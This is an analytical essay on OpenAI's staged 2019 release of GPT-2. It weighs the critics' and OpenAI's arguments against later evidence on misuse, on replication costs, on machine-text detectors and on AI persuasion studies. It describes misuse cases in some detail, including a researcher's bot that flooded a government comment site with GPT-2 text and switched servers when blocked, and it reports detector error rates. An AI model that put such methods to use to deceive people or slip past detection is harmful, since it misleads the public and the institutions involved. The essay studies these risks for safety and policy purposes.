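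The two sides were also arguing about future models. Brundage thought OpenAI's post treated concerns as alarmist unless someone had overwhelming evidence of imminent danger, and called this a very dangerous attitude to advanced AI. OpenAI did not state such a rule, and wrote in the same post that the best time to act is before a risk fully materialises and that it might limit some systems to trusted users. Brundage was objecting to the lesson readers would draw from the GPT-2 example. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, shared this fear even though he considered the GPT-2 decision a mistake. He warned against concluding that OpenAI had simply looked silly, without working out exactly why it was wrong.

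### The right worry at the wrong time

Clark wrote that every misuse on OpenAI's list did happen, but mostly much later and with much better systems, and that the effects had so far been less serious than he had expected. He thought the most disruptive use had been the mass production of low-grade text to make money online, which OpenAI had not listed.

Clark attributed the error to his team asking what an evil version of OpenAI would do with the model. Very few organisations, even among intelligence agencies, had OpenAI's skills, and misuse spread once ordinary people had interfaces as simple as ChatGPT's. He also regretted that OpenAI had run too few experiments. It had tested how readers responded to synthetic news, which he found helpful, but had warned about impersonation without testing it.

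Clark suspected that the delay backfired. He thought that people copied GPT-2 partly to prove OpenAI wrong, and that fewer would have done so if the company had simply published it. Solaiman and colleagues give this some support, reporting that one group published its copy partly to show that it could be done. But Clark also names GROVER and Salesforce's CTRL as products of the reaction, and the makers of both adopted some of OpenAI's caution in their own releases. Nobody can know what they would have built if OpenAI had published everything in February.

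Clark's last argument was that nobody can control a technology that becomes cheap as quickly as GPT-2 did. He estimated that training the model had cost up to $100,000 in 2019 and would cost at most $500 in 2024. This is a strong argument against trying to keep a model secret for good, but a much weaker one against a nine-month delay, which ended before most of the fall in cost had happened.

Clark concluded from this that people who can foresee a misuse are still poor at predicting when it will come and how bad it will be, so they should be slow to demand strict rules based on a forecast. He preferred measures that would be useful in any future, such as government monitoring of what AI systems can do. Brundage's worry about the burden of proof starts from much the same uncertainty but supports the opposite conclusion, because if nobody can time a danger, those who wait for proof that it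 is imminent may act too late. Which lesson fits depends on how much harm each mistake does. With GPT-2, acting too early left some researchers without access for nine months.

### Who should have the model in the meantime

Rowan Zellers, a doctoral student at the University of Washington and one of GROVER's creators, thought that withholding a model was the wrong way to protect people from it. In The Gradient's *Why We Released Grover* (2019), Zellers argued that defenders need a strong generator to study attacks and detect machine-written articles. GROVER could detect its own articles with 92% to 97% accuracy, and it detected 96% of GPT-2's without having been trained on them. Zellers thought the danger of publishing GROVER was small. Propagandists need articles that stay on message, with a matching headline, date and authors, and GROVER still required a lot of human help to produce them.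 A serious adversary could also train a larger model, since the biggest GROVER model had cost only $35,000 to train.

OpenAI's RoBERTa detector later weakened part of this argument, because it did better than one built on GPT-2. Researchers could train such a detector on OpenAI's published samples, without the weights. They do need the weights to study how fine-tuning affects detection, but that doesn't mean everyone should have them. *The Offense Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) concludes that openness probably brings weaker security benefits in AI than in computer security, the field many researchers had borrowed the argument from.

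In practice Zellers's team did not give the largest model to everyone either. They published the smaller models and shared the largest with more than 30 research teams who applied for it, a much wider group than OpenAI's four partners. Zellers said OpenAI's staged release had partly inspired this decision. But Zellers was dissatisfied with it, because checking every applicant took a lot of time and the team had made up the rules by itself. Zellers suggested that researchers could first study the code of a smaller model, and reviewers could then vote on whether to publish the larger model's weights.

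EFF had made a similar complaint about OpenAI in February, doubting that any single organisation could objectively judge the effects of its own work. In *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a report on large models that people can adapt to many tasks, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues at Stanford University proposed to remedy this by having a neutral board, instead of the developer, choose who gets early access during a staged release. For GPT-2, such a board could have admitted critics such as Anandkumar or Lipton, whom OpenAI had no particular reason to invite. But it would have had no power over a laboratory that chose not to take part, and its members would have found it as hard as OpenAI did to predict when serious misuse would begin.

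## What later evidence says on the points in dispute

In 2019 both sides argued mostly from predictions. OpenAI expected misuse, its critics expected others to copy the model quickly, and nobody knew whether a delay would help defenders. Evidence is now available on all three points, although much of it concerns models far stronger than GPT-2.

### Misuse of GPT-2

The clearest demonstration of misuse came a week before the full release and used only the smallest model. In October 2019 the US government was collecting public comments on Idaho's plan to change its Medicaid programme, which provides health insurance for people on low incomes. In *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites Cannot Be Distinguished*, Max Weiss describes how he fine-tuned the 124M model on 18,896 comments about similar plans in other states, after replacing those states' names with Idaho's. The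 model generated about 179,000 comments. Weiss read some 2,000, kept the best half and had a program submit them.

The program submitted 1,001 comments in just over four days, 55% of the 1,810 that the site received. After the first 897, the site seems to have blocked Weiss's laptop, so the program sent the rest through servers in Seattle and Frankfurt. Weiss asked 108 people to distinguish a sample of the fake comments from the other comments. All had passed a test on more obvious examples, but they were right only 49.6% of the time, about as often as if they had guessed. Weiss told the agency which comments were fake and withdrew them.

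Weiss's experiment supports Eric Zelikman's argument that GPT-2's trouble with long texts would not matter in online comments. Weiss kept the comments to 75 to 100 words because longer ones would have given the model more chances to make a revealing mistake. But the experiment also shows a weakness in OpenAI's strategy. Weiss used the 124M model, which OpenAI had published on the first day as the one least likely to do harm, so withholding the larger models did not protect the Medicaid site.

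People could already flood a government site without a language model. In 2017, simple programs that swapped words for synonyms produced most of the 22 million comments on net neutrality. GPT-2 made the fakes harder to recognise, but a site that accepts unlimited comments from one laptop is vulnerable to either method. Weiss recommended CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep programs out.

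There were also signs of real misuse in scientific journals. *Tortured phrases* (Cabanac, Labbé and Magazinov, 2021) collected strange substitutes for standard terms, such as "counterfeit consciousness" for artificial intelligence and "irregular timberland" for random forest, a statistical method. These phrases were most common in *Microprocessors and Microsystems*, an Elsevier journal whose median time from submission to acceptance had dropped from 161 days in 2018–2020 to 25 days in early 2021. Cabanac and colleagues ran OpenAI's GPT-2 detector on the abstracts of the journal's quickly accepted papers and on five comparison sets.

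| Abstracts tested | Number | Share scoring 90% or more for "fake" |
|---|---|---|
| Journal's 2021 volumes, accepted in under 30 days | 389 | 81% |
| Same journal, earlier volumes | 50 | 16% |
| Journals of a mathematical society | 50 | 0% |
| The society's abstracts, translated into Chinese and back | 50 | 20% |
| Chinese abstracts, translated by machine | 50 | 36% |
| Random Elsevier articles from 2021 | 139,236 | 3% |

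The 81% is far above every comparison set, so something unusual had happened at the journal, but this doesn't show that anyone had used GPT-2. Machine translation alone raised the share of high scores from 0% to 20% for the same abstracts. One paper, supposedly about nursing after heart surgery, contained a garbled description of a water-leak detector. Cabanac and colleagues found the original description on an electronics website. It scored 3.5% for "fake", while the garbled copy scored 88%. Someone had probably put the human-written text through a rewriting tool, which free websites offered.

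In *Decontamination of the scientific literature* (2022), Cabanac was more confident that people were using neural text generators to produce nonsensical articles. By then his team was screening new papers every day and had found thousands with tortured phrases. These papers damage the scientific record, but nobody has shown how much of that damage, if any, came from GPT-2.

The best-documented cases from 2019 to 2021 are therefore an experiment that its author reversed and a fraud that probably relied mostly on other tools. These cases support the critics more than OpenAI, but they are not conclusive, because anyone could run GPT-2 in private after November 2019 and a successful propagandist would have had no reason to report it.

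### Persuasion by much stronger models

In *GPT-2 1.5B release*, published with the full model, OpenAI predicted that misuse would become more likely as generated text became more reliable and coherent. Recent models are good enough to test this. For *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 6,923 people, using models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. In the first, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or a model, and then rated their agreement again.

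The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. They moved opinions 8.3 points further than a neutral chat did, and the AI systems moved them another 4.6 points. In a later experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to donate real money to Save the Children.

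The advantage seems to come from the amount of information a model can supply. The debaters wrote about 54 words per reply and took 95 seconds, while the models wrote 294 words almost instantly. When Hackenburg and colleagues restricted a model to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Miles Brundage had emphasised speed in February 2019, and it did matter, but only in models that could also use it to answer someone's objections with relevant facts.

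Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models in two survey experiments with 19,145 people and found them more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements, which are easier to beat than a debating champion. In the earlier experiment by Sarah Kreps and her colleagues, GPT-2's news stories did not change readers' attitudes to immigration. The two methods differ too much for an exact comparison, but the 2026 results are not proof that GPT-2 was dangerous.

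These studies also don't show that AI propaganda works outside an experiment. The participants had agreed to take part, whereas most people online ignore strangers who want to debate policy for ten minutes.

OpenAI's own threat reports suggest that AI has mainly made real malicious operations more efficient. In October 2025 the company said it had disrupted more than 40 malicious networks since February 2024, and that these groups mostly used AI to speed up methods they already had. OpenAI can observe customers who use the models on its servers, but not people who run published weights on their own machines. Its reports could therefore miss misuse by the second group, much as its monitoring of public forums could in 2019.

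### Who copied GPT-2, and at what cost

The critics were right that others could soon build GPT-2. By August 2019 OpenAI knew of more than five groups that had done so, and NVIDIA had trained a similar model with 8.3 billion parameters, more than five times as many as GPT-2. *Megatron-LM* (2019), NVIDIA's paper on the work, reports that training the model took 512 graphics processors and that it set new records on two standard tests of language prediction. Withholding GPT-2 did not slow down a company with NVIDIA's resources.

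It did make things harder for Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich. In June 2019 he announced that he had copied the 1.5B model and would publish it on 1 July unless someone convinced him not to. Google had lent him the computing power through a programme for researchers, so he spent only €600 to €800 of his own money and about 200 hours of work. But his copy performed poorly. On LAMBADA, a word-prediction test where lower scores are better, it scored 109, worse than both GPT-2's 8.6 and the record before GPT-2. In his *Addendum*, Leahy attributed this to differences in the training set-up, since he had at least as much hardware as OpenAI, and admitted that he had also made mistakes in his tests. He thought his model might be less dangerous than the smallest GPT-2.

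Leahy had in any case decided not to publish his model. *The Hacker Learns to Trust*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes his reasons. He spent an hour with Jack Clark, Alec Radford and Jeff Wu of OpenAI, which helped him understand the risks better but did not change his mind about publishing. Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, then persuaded him that someone would eventually build a truly dangerous model, and that by then researchers needed to be used to respecting each other's safety concerns, including concerns that later proved wrong. A commenter there called the decision purely symbolic because the model was so weak. Leahy agreed that it was symbolic, but in his *Addendum* he also suggested that someone might use his model as a shortcut to a better one.

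Leahy had failed to replicate GPT-2, but two master's students at Brown University, Gokaslan and Cohen, succeeded. In August 2019, they and their colleagues published the weights of their own 1.5B model, which did about as well as GPT-2 on most of their tests (*OpenGPT-2*). Neither student had worked on language models before. They adapted the GROVER team's published code, collected web pages linked from Reddit as OpenAI had done, and used computing power from Google that they valued at about $50,000, the same as Jeremy Howard's estimate in February. They argued that many others could do the same and, like Rowan Zellers, that defenders needed strong generators.

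After that, OpenAI was withholding a model even though a near-equivalent was public. In September Salesforce published CTRL, a model with 1.6 billion parameters, which *Introducing a Conditional Transformer Language Model for Controllable Generation* described as the largest language model yet released to the public. So for anyone willing to use a copy, the delay lasted about six months instead of nine.

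A copy that the public could use took six months, which is still longer than the month or two Zachary Lipton predicted. Most of the groups that built a copy earlier did not release it, so technical ability was not the only limit on publication. Some were probably protecting commercial work, while Leahy changed his mind because of an argument about norms. The evidence therefore supports OpenAI's modest claim in February 2019 that it could gain a little time, though the benefit was small and depended on voluntary restraint.

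Reproducing GPT-2 later became very cheap. Willison (2026) quotes a calculation by Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, that the original training used 32 of Google's specialised chips for a week, which comes to about $43,000 at $8 per chip-hour. In January 2026 Karpathy could train a model with a slightly higher average score than GPT-2 on a set of 22 tests in about three hours, for $73. Willison (2024) describes a reproduction that took 90 minutes and cost $20, but only of the smallest GPT-2 model.

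By Karpathy's figures, the cost fell by a factor of about 2.5 each year. At that rate, it would have halved during the nine-month delay, from $43,000 to about $22,000. Few groups that could not afford $43,000 could have afforded $22,000, so falling costs made little difference in that time.

### What became of the partnerships and the detectors

Kris McGuffie and Alex Newhouse of the Middlebury team continued their work in 2020 by testing GPT-3, OpenAI's next and much larger model. They found that it could imitate extremist writing after seeing a few examples in the prompt, whereas they had needed to fine-tune GPT-2 first. This is probably the best example of a lasting benefit of the GPT-2 partnerships, because researchers who already knew how to look for a particular danger could show how quickly it was growing.

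Cabanac and colleagues were among those who used the GPT-2 detector in practice. They complained that OpenAI's report gave a single accuracy figure of 95% without separate rates for missed fakes and false positives, which matter to anyone who might accuse an author of fraud. They therefore treated a high score as a reason to read a paper closely, and based their accusations on copied images, invented references and meaningless sentences. OpenAI had recommended combining detection with human judgement in 2019.

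The detector could still recognise some text from newer models. When Catherine Gao of Northwestern University and her colleagues tried it on 50 medical abstracts from ChatGPT in late 2022, it gave most high scores for being machine-written and nearly all the human originals low ones. Abstracts are long enough for the detector to work well, and nobody in that test was trying to evade it.

In January 2023 OpenAI published a more general classifier, for text from many different models, but withdrew it that July because of its low accuracy. In OpenAI's own tests, it caught 26% of the AI-written texts and wrongly flagged 9% of the human ones. If 1% of a million posts were synthetic, these rates would give 2,600 correct flags and 89,100 false ones, so fewer than 3% of the flags would be right. The test was harder than the one in 2019, when the detector had to recognise only GPT-2. But OpenAI had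 correctly predicted in November 2019 that detection would become harder as models grew.

None of this research strictly required a delay. Weiss used a model that was already public, and OpenAI could have published its detector and two million sample texts in February along with all four models. A delay helps most when defenders can protect themselves before attackers get the model. Researchers learned useful things about the risk during this delay, but it led to very little protection. In November 2019 no website had a reliable detector, and most government comment sites were presumably as vulnerable as the one Weiss had tested.

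### GPT-2 as a precedent

Several developers followed OpenAI's example in 2019. According to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, the software company Hugging Face held back some of its own models, and Salesforce drew on the Partnership on AI's work on publication when deciding to release CTRL. AI21 Labs, an Israeli company, published only a 345M version of its text generator, noting that it was no larger than the public versions of GPT-2 and GROVER. But Leahy later co-founded EleutherAI, a volunteer group that began publishing the weights of its own GPT-3-style models in 2021.

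OpenAI soon stopped publishing its main language models. In 2020 it offered GPT-3 through an API, which lets customers' programs use a model on the company's servers. OpenAI said this made misuse easier to deal with. It also avoided a release that could not be undone, which had made the GPT-2 decision hard. But the API also gave OpenAI a product to sell, so it is hard to tell how much of the change came from the lessons of 2019.

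OpenAI next published the weights of a language model in August 2025, when it released gpt-oss in two sizes on the same day. It had postponed the release to run more safety tests. In one, it fine-tuned the larger model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, to see what a malicious user could get from it. The fine-tuned model stayed below the level that OpenAI's safety rules classed as "high" capability, and outside experts reviewed the method. In 2019 OpenAI had no such threshold and watched what people did with smaller versions of GPT-2. When a release can't be undone, testing the worst case beforehand is more useful than watching how people use smaller versions, provided that the testers try as hard as a real adversary would.

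These tests left out the danger that had worried OpenAI most about GPT-2. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported that in April 2025 the company stopped assessing whether its models could manipulate people before releasing them, and would rely on its terms of service and monitoring instead. One outside safety researcher told Goldman and Kahn this was reasonable because persuasion is hard to measure before release. But Hackenburg and colleagues have since shown that researchers can measure it, and terms of service are much harder to enforce once people have a model's weights. OpenAI also said it might release a very risky model if a competitor had already released a similar one. It had reasoned similarly about the 355M model in 2019, when it noted how many groups could build their own.

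Anthropic's limited release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 is closer to the original GPT-2 decision. Anthropic said the model was much better at hacking than earlier ones, and gave it only to selected organisations so they could secure their software. By June, people online were citing GPT-2 as an earlier false alarm from the AI industry.

Anthropic's warning about hacking is easier to test than OpenAI's warning about GPT-2. Testers can see whether a model breaks into a system, but the harm from fake articles depends on how readers react to them. To support its warning in February 2019, OpenAI had some impressive samples and a list of possible misuses.

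Restricting access also suited the danger from Mythos better than the danger from GPT-2. With GPT-2, OpenAI had no flaw to fix and no particular defender to warn. The organisations that received Mythos could find and repair flaws in their own software before attackers had a similar tool. Because Anthropic had not published the weights, it could widen access in steps and reverse a step that went badly. In June it released a model of the same class for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

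The charge that OpenAI raised a false alarm still has some merit. OpenAI chose to lead with the risks, and many people remember it as the company that called a harmless program too dangerous to release. If they now dismiss a well-founded warning, the way OpenAI presented GPT-2 is partly to blame. Nobody has measured how much the episode reduced trust. It also had some real benefits, including a few months of debate, the partners' research and a trial of staged release that several other developers copied. OpenAI could have had most of these benefits with a quieter announcement and earlier access for academics, and it would have given its critics much less to mock.

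One harmless outcome can't show that a precaution was foolish. A laboratory that delays every model with a one-in-ten chance of doing serious harm will look wrong nine times out of ten, even if its estimates are accurate. The public can judge such a laboratory fairly only if the laboratory says in advance how likely it thinks the harm is and what evidence would change its mind, and OpenAI did neither in February 2019.
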